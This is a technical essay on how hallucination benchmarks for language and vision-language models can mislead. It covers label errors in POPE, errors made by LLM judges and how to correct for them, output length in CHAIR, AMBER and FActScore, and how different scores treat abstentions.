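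The change in class balance explains only a small part of the new ranking. If half of RePOPE's questions were positive and each model kept its recall and false positive rate, InternVL2.5-26B would rank eighth instead of tenth, and InternVL2.5-78B would rank third instead of second.

POPE therefore puts a mitigation method that makes a model more cautious at a disadvantage. If parsley is wrongly labeled as broccoli, a model that stops making the same mistake loses a true positive. CAST had 83 fewer true positives than its baseline on the popular version, and some of those may have been among the 140 wrong labels or the roughly 207 ambiguous ones.

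### A confidence score that seemed worse than chance

Label errors can also distort AUROC. *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which a small vision-language model answers easy questions about a picture and passes harder ones to a larger model. The system gives each answer a reliability score. Ding and Zhang measured how well this score and two simpler ones separated right answers from wrong ones, first with POPE's labels and then with RePOPE's.

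| Score | AUROC, POPE | AUROC, RePOPE |
|---|---|---|
| SpecLook's reliability score | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| The small model's confidence | 56.4% | 65.4% |
| Confidence score from SpecEyes, an earlier system | 44.4% | 55.5% |

Suppose that label errors are unrelated to the score. Let *a* be the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong, and *b* the share of answers marked right that really are right. Then:

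- Measured AUROC − ½ = (*a* + *b* − 1) × (true AUROC − ½)

Errors of this kind pull AUROC toward 50% but cannot push it below 50% unless the labels are less accurate than random guessing. The SpecEyes score fell below 50%, which suggests the label errors were concentrated among confident answers.

Ding and Zhang's other results fit this explanation. The small model answered 3,899 POPE questions by itself after a single look, with at least 98% confidence, and usually answered that the object was absent. By POPE's labels, 234 of these answers were wrong. RePOPE reversed 137 of those labels and dropped another 41 questions as ambiguous, leaving 56 errors. Dropping ambiguous questions may also have made the test easier, so corrected labels may not account for all of the gain in AUROC.

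### What a judge's errors do to a hallucination rate

Nobody can label free-form answers in advance, because there are too many ways to answer. Researchers therefore often ask a language model to judge each one. Let *r* be the true hallucination rate. The judge's sensitivity, Se, is its recall for hallucinations, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of sound answers it passes. The rate it reports is then:

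- Observed rate = *r* × Se + (1 − *r*) × (1 − Sp)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and a model hallucinates in 100 of 1,000 answers. The judge catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so the measured rate is 17%. If a mitigation method halves the true rate to 5%, the judge catches 40 of the 50 hallucinations and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950, so the measured rate is 13.5%. The measured rate therefore falls by only about a fifth. If the method removed every hallucination, the judge would still flag 10% of the answers.

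The change in the observed rate equals the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), a factor called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags sound and hallucinated answers equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking J before trusting any correction based on it.

The correction comes from solving the formula for *r*:

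- *r* = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, (0.17 − 0.1) / 0.7 gives 10% and (0.135 − 0.1) / 0.7 gives 5%. Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for screening tests in epidemiology. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models and adds a confidence interval.

Researchers must estimate Se and Sp by comparing the judge with human labels, and small errors in these estimates can change the corrected rates a lot. If people check 200 sound answers, the estimate of Sp will typically be off by about two percentage points. With an estimate of 0.88 instead of 0.90, the corrected rates in the example become 7.4% and 2.2%, so a halving looks like a 70% reduction. The lower J is, the more the correction magnifies such errors.

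### When the method changes the judge's errors

The correction also assumes that mitigation doesn't change Se and Sp, but it may, because many methods change how a model writes. Suppose a method leaves the true rate at 10% but produces plainer answers, so the judge's specificity rises from 0.90 to 0.95. The observed rate falls from 17% to 12.5%, a larger drop than when hallucinations were actually halved. Correcting with the old error rates exaggerates the false improvement further, giving a fall from 10% to 3.6%.

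Answer style can have an even larger effect on real judges. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected 900 answers to 300 questions from three small open models and had a person mark each answer as factually correct or not. A second person independently labeled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81). Seven language models then judged the same 900 answers by comparing them with short reference answers.

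Valjakka and colleagues varied what the judges had to look for. Under a faithfulness prompt, the judges had to count anything the reference did not support as a hallucination. Under a factual-correctness prompt, they had to count only contradictions and false specific claims. If the reference is "Michio Sugeno" and the model adds, correctly, that he is Japanese, the answer fails under the first criterion and passes under the second. The table shows results for two judges on Mistral-7B's answers, with rates calculated from the published error counts.

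| Judge and prompt | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate (human labels: 51%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 100% | 2% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4, factual correctness | 89% | 73% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness | 88% | 81% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual correctness | 87% | 84% | 52% |

GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers, apparently because it applied the faithfulness prompt literally. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged fewer with the same prompt. A more capable judge is therefore not enough if the prompt describes the wrong criterion. A better prompt didn't help every judge either. With the factual-correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral-7B's answers.

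In another experiment, Valjakka and colleagues removed the elaborations from answers and judged the shortened answers with the same faithfulness prompt. The share of sound answers that the judge flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The judge stopped wrongly flagging 45 answers and started wrongly flagging four. A mitigation method that only stopped a model from elaborating would get the same benefit from such a judge, even if none of the removed details were false.

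Fiedler gives an example in which a judge's different error rates for two models reverse their ranking. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
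|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models makes the estimate much worse, and its confidence interval doesn't reflect the error. Using separate rates removes this false certainty but makes the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the accuracy that people measured on a small sample, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's marks on all the answers and on that sample. It gives the adjustment less weight when the judge is poor. Of the methods here, only PPI++ produced an estimate in the right direction, though its interval still doesn't contain the true value.

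These are two different models, not one model before and after mitigation. A prompt or decoding change would probably alter the judge's error rates less, but training on preferred answers can change a model's style considerably. Checking whether the error rates change requires human labels for answers from both versions.

Without human labels, comparing several judges can show that they disagree but not which is right. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates an AI dental hygiene coach, five judges assessed 200 responses from each of two models. The hallucination rates they reported ranged from 3.5% to 39%. All five flagged Qwen3-8B more often than Granite-4.1-8B, but the gap was 17.5 points with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge and 1.0 to 3.5 points with the others, whose intervals all included zero. GPT-6.1 Sol may have caught hallucinations that the others missed,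 or it may have objected to something else in Qwen's responses. At least one other judge confirmed 68% of its flags, compared with 80% to 96% of the other judges' flags, which is consistent with either explanation.

### Five factuality judges against human labels

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested whether judges give reliable hallucination rates for whole systems. They used a benchmark of 11 datasets in which people had marked whether a document supported a claim, and split one into four, making 14. The five judges were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three open models trained for fact-checking.

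The two best judges, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had almost the same average balanced accuracy, 76.2% and 77.4%. But on nine of the 14 datasets, fewer than 65% of the claims flagged by at least one judge were flagged by both. They also tended to make different errors. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to questions, GPT-4-turbo passed 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B these two rates were nearly reversed. If 10% of claims were unsupported, the formula implies a measured hallucination rate of about 34% with GPT-4-turbo and about 49% with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B.

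On one set of dialogue summaries, all five judges had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%. But GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 points, depending on which system wrote the summaries, while the two smallest judges overestimated it. The errors grew when Godbole and Jia scored whole summaries, counting a summary as hallucinated if any claim in it was unsupported. GPT-4-turbo's worst underestimate rose to 29.8 points.

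The size of the error also depended on which system wrote the text. On summaries of recent news, GPT-4-turbo misjudged the room for improvement by 7.3 points for small models but only 0.8 points for larger ones. All five judges were too strict with heavily paraphrased claims and too lenient with claims that copied most of their words from the document. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high word overlap. A mitigation method could therefore get a better score by making a model copy more of its source.

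When comparing pairs of systems, GPT-4-turbo disagreed with the human labels on whether the difference was significant about 26% of the time on average, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B about 20%. No judge reversed a difference that was significant under the human labels. This is reassuring about large improvements, but mitigation papers often report small ones.

Godbole and Jia also tried to correct the rates. They estimated Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's error rates on text from one system, then used the formula to correct the judge's hallucination rates for five other systems. As an alternative, they adjusted the judge's threshold until it gave the right hallucination rate for the first system. The table shows the average error in the estimated rates, in percentage points.

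| Dataset | No correction | Formula | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to MARCO questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Yelp business descriptions | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula helped on only one of the four datasets, while adjusting the threshold helped on all of them. The formula did worst when Godbole and Jia estimated the error rates from the system that hallucinated least. On CNN/Daily Mail, the average error then rose from 4.5 to 65.6 points, because that system had produced too few hallucinations to estimate what share of them the judge catches. Anyone who calibrates a judge on the output of a successful mitigation method could have the same problem.

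### Detectors ranked by word overlap

Developers of hallucination detectors need labels too, and many have used word overlap instead of a judge. ROUGE-L, a metric designed for summaries, measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. Researchers commonly label an answer as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested six detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to three question sets, first with these labels and then with labels from GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the average AUROC of four of the detectors.

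| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | **0.765** | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | **0.817** | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | **0.760** | 0.782 | **0.712** |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers to a question differ in meaning, ranks first for both models with the judge's labels but for neither with ROUGE. On Llama's answers, eRank, which like Eigenscore relies on the model's hidden states, drops from first of the six methods with ROUGE to fourth with the judge's labels. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer, changed most. For Mistral on one dataset, its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31%. The paper reports this drop as 45.9%, which is relative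 to the lower score.

ROUGE labels raised detectors' AUROC in most cases, whereas label errors unrelated to a detector's score would have lowered it. The likely reason is answer length. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 on ROUGE whether or not they were correct, and both Eigenscore and eRank correlated strongly with length (0.76 to 0.89). Detectors whose scores depended on length therefore matched labels that also depended on it. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers raised AUROC on one dataset from 0.852 to 0.964, although the facts were the same.

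The link between length and wrong answers is not only an artifact of ROUGE, because wrong answers also tended to be longer under GPT-4o-mini's labels. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of several answers to the same question detected Mistral's errors with an AUROC of 0.713 under those labels. That beat all five other detectors except semantic entropy.

Three annotators checked 200 of Mistral's answers to compare the labels from GPT-4o-mini and ROUGE. They judged about 74% of the answers that GPT-4o-mini had labeled as hallucinated to be wrong, compared with 40% of those that ROUGE had labeled as hallucinated. The sample deliberately included cases where the two disagreed, so neither figure measures how often the labels are wrong in general. But GPT-4o-mini's labels are clearly imperfect too, so the AUROC values based on them are only approximate.

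A better threshold would not make ROUGE agree well with human judgments. Valjakka and colleagues found that agreement was highest at thresholds between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3. Even at those thresholds, kappa was only 0.40 to 0.48, about half the agreement between their two annotators.

Other shortcuts in test data can inflate results. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, got nearly perfect detection scores on widely used benchmarks with a simple measure of text similarity that uses nothing from inside the model. When they tested 22 detectors on 12 open models and controlled for such shortcuts, most of the established detectors did little better than chance. The consistent exceptions were SAPLMA and their own method, DRIFT, which both train a classifier on hidden states from the model's upper layers.

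## Free-form answers, length and missing recall

Even with perfect labels and a perfect judge, a hallucination score for free-form text would depend on how much the model writes. CHAIRi and most similar scores are precision measures. They measure the share of a model's statements that are false and ignore what it left out, so a model can improve its score by saying less. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which a model gets a perfect CHAIR score by naming one object correctly in the entire test and writing "A natural scene" for every other picture.

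### Two instructions, two rankings

In the original POPE paper, Li and colleagues asked five models for "a short caption" of each picture and then for "a brief description". The two instructions mean nearly the same thing, but the scores differed greatly.

| Model | CHAIRi, caption | CHAIRi, description | CHAIRs, caption | CHAIRs, description | Words, caption | Words, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
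| InstructBLIP | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 116.2 |
| LLaVA | 10.5 | 18.8 | 32.7 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 90.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.1 | 18.2 | 15.0 | 36.2 | 11.6 | 45.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 14.8 | 30.2 | 25.4 | 76.8 | 35.8 | 98.5 |

Four of the models wrote more when asked for a description, and all four scored worse. LLaVA had a lower CHAIRi than MultiModal-GPT with the first instruction and a higher one with the second. Length doesn't fully explain the scores, since MiniGPT-4 wrote the longest descriptions but had the second-lowest CHAIRi.

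InstructBLIP had by far the best scores. Just 2.5% of the objects it mentioned were not in the picture, but it wrote only about eight words per picture. When Kaul and colleagues asked it to describe pictures in detail, its median response was 525 characters, and the share of absent objects was 29%. They used a different program to find the objects, but that can hardly explain so large a rise.

### Errors per statement and errors per response

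CHAIRi is an error rate per statement, while CHAIRs is an error rate per response. If each of *n* statements is false with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

- Share of responses with at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is 2%, 18% of responses with 10 statements contain an error, compared with 45% of responses with 30. A mitigation method that halved *p* to 1% but lengthened responses from 10 statements to 30 would therefore raise the share of responses with an error from 18% to 26%. Another method could leave *p* at 2%, cut responses from 30 statements to 10, and appear to remove more than half of the hallucinations.

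The two rates can also rank models differently. With the caption instruction, mPLUG-Owl had a higher CHAIRi than LLaVA (14.8 vs. 10.5) but a lower CHAIRs (25.4 vs. 32.7), because its captions were about half as long.

In practice, errors are not independent. A model that invents a bench may mention it again two sentences later. For a given number of false statements, such clusters lower the share of responses that contain an error. If 100 responses of 30 statements each contain 60 false statements in total, about 45 responses will have an error when errors are independent, but only 20 when they always come in threes within a response.

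Solving the formula for *n* gives a rough estimate of how many objects a typical response mentions, which is useful when a paper publishes both rates but not the length:

- *n* ≈ ln(1 − rate per response) / ln(1 − rate per statement)

This gives 3.6 objects per caption and 4.7 per description for LLaVA, and 1.4 in both cases for InstructBLIP. Clustered errors make the estimate too low, but it follows the published lengths fairly well.

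The estimate helps explain a discrepancy between the two critiques of contrastive decoding. With greedy decoding and no mitigation method, CHAIRs was 21.6 in Yin and colleagues' results and 50.0 in Bendre and colleagues'. Bendre and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to "Describe this image in detail" for 500 COCO images and allowed up to 1,024 tokens. Yin and colleagues don't state the prompt, the length limit or which of their three models produced the 21.6.

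The formula gives about 3.3 objects per caption for Yin and colleagues and 4.6 for Bendre and colleagues, so shorter captions probably explain part of the difference. CHAIRi also differed, at 7.2 and 13.9. Length could have contributed to that too, since Zohrabi and colleagues found that hallucinated objects tend to come late in a description. Another possible explanation is that the papers used different models. The comparisons within each paper can still be valid, but CHAIR scores are not comparable between the two.

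### Adding recall to image descriptions

*AMBER* (2023) is a benchmark that measures what a description leaves out. Its free-form part has 1,004 images and four scores:

- CHAIR = CHAIRi, but calculated for each response and then averaged
- Cover = share of the objects in the picture that the response mentions
- Hal = the same rate per response as CHAIRs
- Cog = how often the model names objects from a list of likely human mistakes

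Cover is recall over objects, not coverage in the sense of the share of questions a model answers. AMBER also has a summary score, ½ × (1 − CHAIR + F1), where F1 comes from a separate set of yes/no questions. This score leaves out Cover, so shorter descriptions can still improve it.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, directly measured how output length affects AMBER scores. They took a model already trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on pairs of better and worse answers, then prompted it for longer outputs and scored it at five lengths. The last column of the table is calculated from the formula for *n*, and the other scores are percentages.

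| Length in tokens | CHAIR | Cover | Hal | Estimated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 2.4 | 35.4 | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| 64 | 3.1 | 44.0 | 12.8 | 4.3 |
| 128 | 4.3 | 55.3 | 24.6 | 6.4 |
| 256 | 4.6 | 56.8 | 26.2 | 6.5 |

Hal rises ninefold and CHAIR more than doubles from the shortest length to the longest. At 16 tokens, the model has lower CHAIR and Hal than any mitigation method in Chen and Li's main comparison (the best CHAIR there is 2.1 and the best Hal is 11.6), but it mentions less than a quarter of the objects.

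Chen and Li's own method, Language Bias Penalty (LBP), discourages a model from learning answers it could produce without the picture. At 128 tokens, LBP had a lower Hal than DPO (19.4 vs. 24.6) and almost the same Cover (55.1 vs. 55.3). Since the two models' descriptions were equally long and mentioned about as many objects, this is good evidence that LBP reduced errors without leaving more out. At 16 and 32 tokens, the two methods hardly differed.

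### Do mitigation methods make descriptions less complete?

Many recent studies report Cover next to the error rates, so readers can check. The next table shows some of the AMBER results that Chen and Li collected or measured, again with the estimated number of objects.

| Base model and method | CHAIR | Cover | Hal | Estimated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no method | 8.5 | 50.5 | 39.1 | 5.6 |
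| CCA-LLaVA | 8.1 | 45.9 | 32.1 | 4.6 |
| OPA-DPO | 2.2 | 47.9 | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| MFPO | 4.1 | 55.7 | 22.5 | 6.1 |
| LBP | 3.5 | 53.2 | 18.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, no method | 8.5 | 69.5 | 52.8 | 8.5 |
| DPO | 5.7 | 58.2 | 30.3 | 6.2 |
| LBP | 5.4 | 58.0 | 28.3 | 6.0 |

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, MFPO and LBP reduced errors and found more objects, so saying less can't explain their gains. OPA-DPO had the fewest errors and lost 2.6 points of Cover, a small loss compared with its 70% reduction in Hal.

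CCA-LLaVA's improvement is less convincing because its Hal fell by seven points while its CHAIR barely changed. The formula predicts that its Hal would have been about 37.6 if it had still mentioned 5.6 objects per response, so most of the drop probably came from mentioning fewer objects.

The results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a newer and stronger model, are also doubtful. LBP cut Hal by 46% but lowered Cover by 11.5 points. In the length experiment, going from 128 to 64 tokens cut Hal by 48% and lowered Cover by 11.3 points. That experiment used a different model, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that shorter descriptions could explain much of the gain. On Object HalBench, another test of image descriptions, LBP raised the share of responses with an invented object from 13.4% to 17.0%. LBP did beat DPO under identical training, as Chen and Li stress, but both did worse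 than the untrained model on that benchmark.

Other studies also report errors and detail together. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) reports that its method had the best error scores in most of the AMBER settings it tested, with similar or higher Cover on most models. In *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026), an earlier method, PAI, lowered CHAIRs from 48.2 with ordinary sampling to 41.6, but it also lowered F1 over objects from 73.8 to 71.7. If precision in that F1 equals one minus CHAIRi, recall fell from about 65% to 60%.

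Nam and Jeong leave Cover out of their main results. Their method lowered CHAIR on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 7.9 to 1.8 and Hal from 36.8 to 9.6. The estimated number of objects was 5.6 both before and after, which suggests that the descriptions did not get much shorter. But this estimate can't replace Cover, because the two can move in opposite directions. For HSA-DPO, one of the methods in Chen and Li's comparison, the estimate rises from 5.1 to 6.8 objects while Cover falls by three points.

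Cover and CHAIR both count only objects, so they miss wrong colors, numbers, actions and positions. Chen and Li therefore had three annotators count six kinds of error in descriptions of 100 pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B made 155 errors, DPO made 137 and LBP made 83, in descriptions of nearly equal average length. DPO greatly reduced the number of invented objects but increased errors in almost every other category, so CHAIR would have measured only the improvement.

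### Free-form and yes/no hallucinations

A yes/no test avoids the problem of length, but its results may not carry over to free-form text. In an example from Kaul and colleagues, a model correctly answered that a picture of a fruit store contained no apples or oranges. When they asked it to describe the same picture in detail, it wrote that apples and oranges were on display as well as bananas.

In the THRONE benchmark, a model describes each of 5,000 COCO images in detail. Language models then judge, from the description alone, whether it implies that each of 80 kinds of object is present. This avoids some of CHAIR's mistakes, such as counting a "toilet seat" as a chair. Three language models each answer three wordings of the question, and THRONE ignores any case where the nine answers differ. Because it checks every kind of object, it measures recall as well as precision.

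Across 11 models, the rank correlation between THRONE and POPE was only 0.2. It rose to 0.4 when Kaul and colleagues extended POPE to all 80 objects in every picture. Eleven models are too few for a precise estimate, but a model's rank on POPE was clearly a poor guide to its rank on the descriptions THRONE scores. In three pairs of older and newer models, the newer one generally did better on POPE and slightly worse on THRONE.

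To combine precision P and recall R, THRONE uses a weighted version of F1:

- F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

F1 is the case where β is 1. Kaul and colleagues set β to 0.5, which gives more weight to precision, because they consider a hallucinated object worse than an omitted one. MiniGPT-4 had a precision of 81.7% and a recall of 59.8%, while InstructBLIP had 70.8% and 74.3%. The choice of β changes which model leads here: InstructBLIP is ahead on F1, 72.5 to 69.0, but MiniGPT-4 is ahead on F0.5, 76.1 to 71.5. THRONE's main score first averages precision and recall over the 80 kinds of object, and calculated that way, InstructBLIP is narrowly ahead on F0.5 too.

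Kaul and colleagues also tried a mitigation method that trains a model to list the objects that are present and absent before it writes anything else. With the larger of their two training sets, LLaVA-1.5's precision on THRONE rose from 69.9% to 86.1% and its recall from 56.4% to 77.0%. Its F1 on POPE rose only from 86.1 to 86.7, so anyone relying on POPE would have missed most of the improvement. However, the training used COCO's labels, which cover the same 80 kinds of object as the test.

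### Long factual answers

*FActScore* (2023) evaluates free-form answers, such as biographies or medical explanations, which have no fixed list of objects to check. It splits each answer into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and checks each fact against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that the source supports, averaged over the prompts that the model answers.

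*FActScore* acknowledges that its score measures precision and not recall, and that a model can raise it by stating fewer facts or declining to answer more often. The released code therefore includes a length penalty. If an answer has fewer than 10 facts, the code multiplies its score by exp(1 − 10/*n*), where *n* is the number of facts. An answer with five facts, all correct, then scores 37% instead of 100%. The penalty disappears at 10 facts, so it discourages very short answers but does not reward further detail.

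The score also gives every fact equal weight, as *OpenFActScore* (2025) points out. A wrong drug dose counts as much as a wrong middle name, and a model can raise its score by adding trivial true facts. Chen and Li describe a similar problem with CHAIR, where a model can improve its score by repeatedly mentioning a few obvious objects.

F1@K adds a form of recall. It comes from the 2024 work that introduced LongFact, a set of prompts for long answers, and SAFE, a program that checks each statement with web searches. Nobody can list everything that a good answer about, say, the Eiffel Tower should contain, so the user of the metric chooses a number K of true statements that counts as complete. With S supported and N unsupported statements, *VERISCORE* (2024) gives the formulas as:

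- Precision: P = S / (S + N)
- Recall: R = min(S / K, 1)
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

Suppose one model gives a short answer with 12 statements, all true, and another gives a long answer with 32 true statements and 8 false ones. Both have more than 10 facts, so FActScore is 100% for the short answer and 80% for the long one, with or without the penalty. F1@K depends on K:

| K | Short answer (12 true, 0 false) | Long answer (32 true, 8 false) |
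|---|---|---|
| 10 | **100%** | 88.9% |
| 15 | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| 30 | 57.1% | **88.9%** |
| 64 | 31.6% | **61.5%** |

The short answer scores higher if K is below 15 and lower if K is above 15. Once an answer has K true statements, more true statements can raise its score only by raising precision.

*VERISCORE* sets K to the median number of statements that the tested models make in each subject area, so a model's score depends on the other models in the test. Adding a few verbose models raises K and can lower the score of a concise model whose answers have not changed. A mitigation study should therefore use the same K before and after the mitigation.

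*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) has a firmer basis for K. In its main task, K is the number of claims the user asks the answer to include. In open-ended questions, any supported statement counts toward K, so recall is closer to a quota of true statements. *FactReasoner* (2025) notes the further assumption that the pieces of information do not overlap, which a model would violate by saying the same thing in several ways.

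The choice of K is easier to examine when a paper reports precision and recall as well as F1@K. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of training for long-form factuality, reports all three.

### HalluHard and its two units

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model asks the tested model two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The tested model must cite sources for its claims, and a claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source does not exist or does not support it.

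In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. In programming, it is the share of whole responses with at least one invented package, import or function call, because checking a line of code without its context would produce false alarms. The overall score is the average of the four rates. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had an overall score of 30.2%, with rates of 33.0% for law, 29.6% for research, 29.2% for medicine and 29.0% for programming.

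If 29.6% of claims are false and errors are independent, 83% of responses with five claims contain at least one false claim. That figure would be lower if false claims cluster in the same responses, but the model was probably still much more reliable in programming than in research, even though the two scores are almost the same.

Fan and colleagues recognize that a model can raise its precision by making fewer, less informative claims. To limit this, they check a random sample of up to five claims from each response instead of measuring recall. Sampling saves money and stops long responses from dominating the average. But the expected error rate in a random sample is the same as in the full response, so a model that makes only five safe claims still has an advantage over one that makes 40 riskier ones.

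In their tests of reasoning effort on legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly the same hallucination rate at low effort (46.2%) and high effort (44.8%). But the number of checked claims rose from 1,184 to 1,454, because fewer responses contained under five claims. The rates imply that supported claims rose from about 637 to 803 and false ones from about 547 to 651, and the hallucination rate reflects neither increase. The true increases were probably larger, since the limit of five checked claims per response hides any growth in longer responses. The model also cited 46% more distinct sources.

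### When a short answer is better

Leaving something out is not always a failure. Someone who asks for a caption doesn't want a list of everything in the room, and a lawyer may prefer two reliable precedents to ten that need checking. If a model is unsure whether there is a bench in the background, not mentioning it may be the best choice. The AMBER benchmark reflects a mild version of this view, describing the ideal response as one with as few hallucinations as possible and no significant loss of Cover.

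But users can get shorter answers by asking for them, without any mitigation method. A method is worth adopting only if it makes fewer errors than the original model at the same level of detail. Length plays much the same role here as the decision threshold does in yes/no tests.

How much detail to give up depends on how much harm an error does. In the F1@K example, the long answer adds 20 true statements and 8 false ones, so it is better only if a false statement does less harm than 2.5 true ones do good. A tourist reading about the Eiffel Tower might accept that tradeoff, but a doctor checking a dose probably would not.

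## How scores treat "I don't know"

On a short factual test, a model that is unsure can abstain instead of answering. Each response is correct, wrong or an abstention, and whoever designs the score has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

The table uses six scores to compare two invented models on the same 100 questions. Model A answers 60 questions correctly and 34 incorrectly, and abstains on 6. Model B answers 20 correctly and 24 incorrectly, and abstains on 56. In the formulas, *c*, *w* and *a* are the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and *n* is their total. Bold marks the better result.

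| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / *n* | **60%** | 20% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | *w* / *n* | 34% | **24%** |
| Attempted accuracy | *c* / (*c* + *w*) | **64%** | 45% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*w* + *a*) | **62%** | 28% |
| Correct minus wrong | 100 × (*c* − *w*) / *n* | **+26** | −4 |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | *w* / (*w* + *a*) | 85% | **30%** |

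Of the answers a user would receive, 36% of A's are wrong, compared with 55% of B's, even though A's hallucination rate in the last row is almost three times B's.

If two models have the same accuracy, the other five scores rank them in the same order, because each then depends only on the number of wrong answers. The scores can disagree only when accuracy differs, and mitigation often changes accuracy.

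### Definitions and names

Wei and colleagues defined the F-score for SimpleQA as the harmonic mean of accuracy, which they call "overall correct", and attempted accuracy, which they call "correct given attempted". They compare these two measures to recall and precision.

The last two scores come from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models can't search the web, and the prompt instructs them to answer only if confident. The main score is correct minus wrong, which Jackson and colleagues called the Omniscience Index. On its current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis calls this the net score and defines the hallucination rate as before.

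AA-Omniscience also has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough. If the energy content of a fuel is 24.8 million Btu per ton, the answer "25" gets this grade. Such answers count in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not in the numerator, so they lower it.

SimpleQA has no such grade, but vague answers can still avoid being marked incorrect. Under the grading model's instructions, if the right number is 120k, "100k" is incorrect but "around 100k" is not attempted. A mitigation method that made answers vaguer could therefore lower the error rate without improving the model's knowledge.

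The same name can also refer to different scores. *Chinese SafetyQA* (2024), a test of safety knowledge modeled on SimpleQA, calls the F-score "accuracy". By that definition, model B's accuracy would be 28% instead of 20%.

### What the AA-Omniscience rate measures

The AA-Omniscience rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis describes it as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have refused or admitted to not knowing. That is worth measuring, but the rate has some odd properties.

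Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions, and its confidence is accurate. To maximize its net score, it should answer all of them, getting about 80 right and 20 wrong. Its net score would be high, at about +60, but its hallucination rate would be 100% because it never abstained.

The rate can also get worse when a model learns something. If model B learned the answers to 20 of the 56 questions it had declined, it would have 40 correct answers, 24 wrong ones and 36 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would rise from 30% to 40%, even though it made no new errors.

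Errors in the reference answers matter more as models improve. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have a faulty reference answer or some other defect. A model that answered every question truthfully could therefore be graded 97% correct and 3% wrong, which is a hallucination rate of 100% under this formula.

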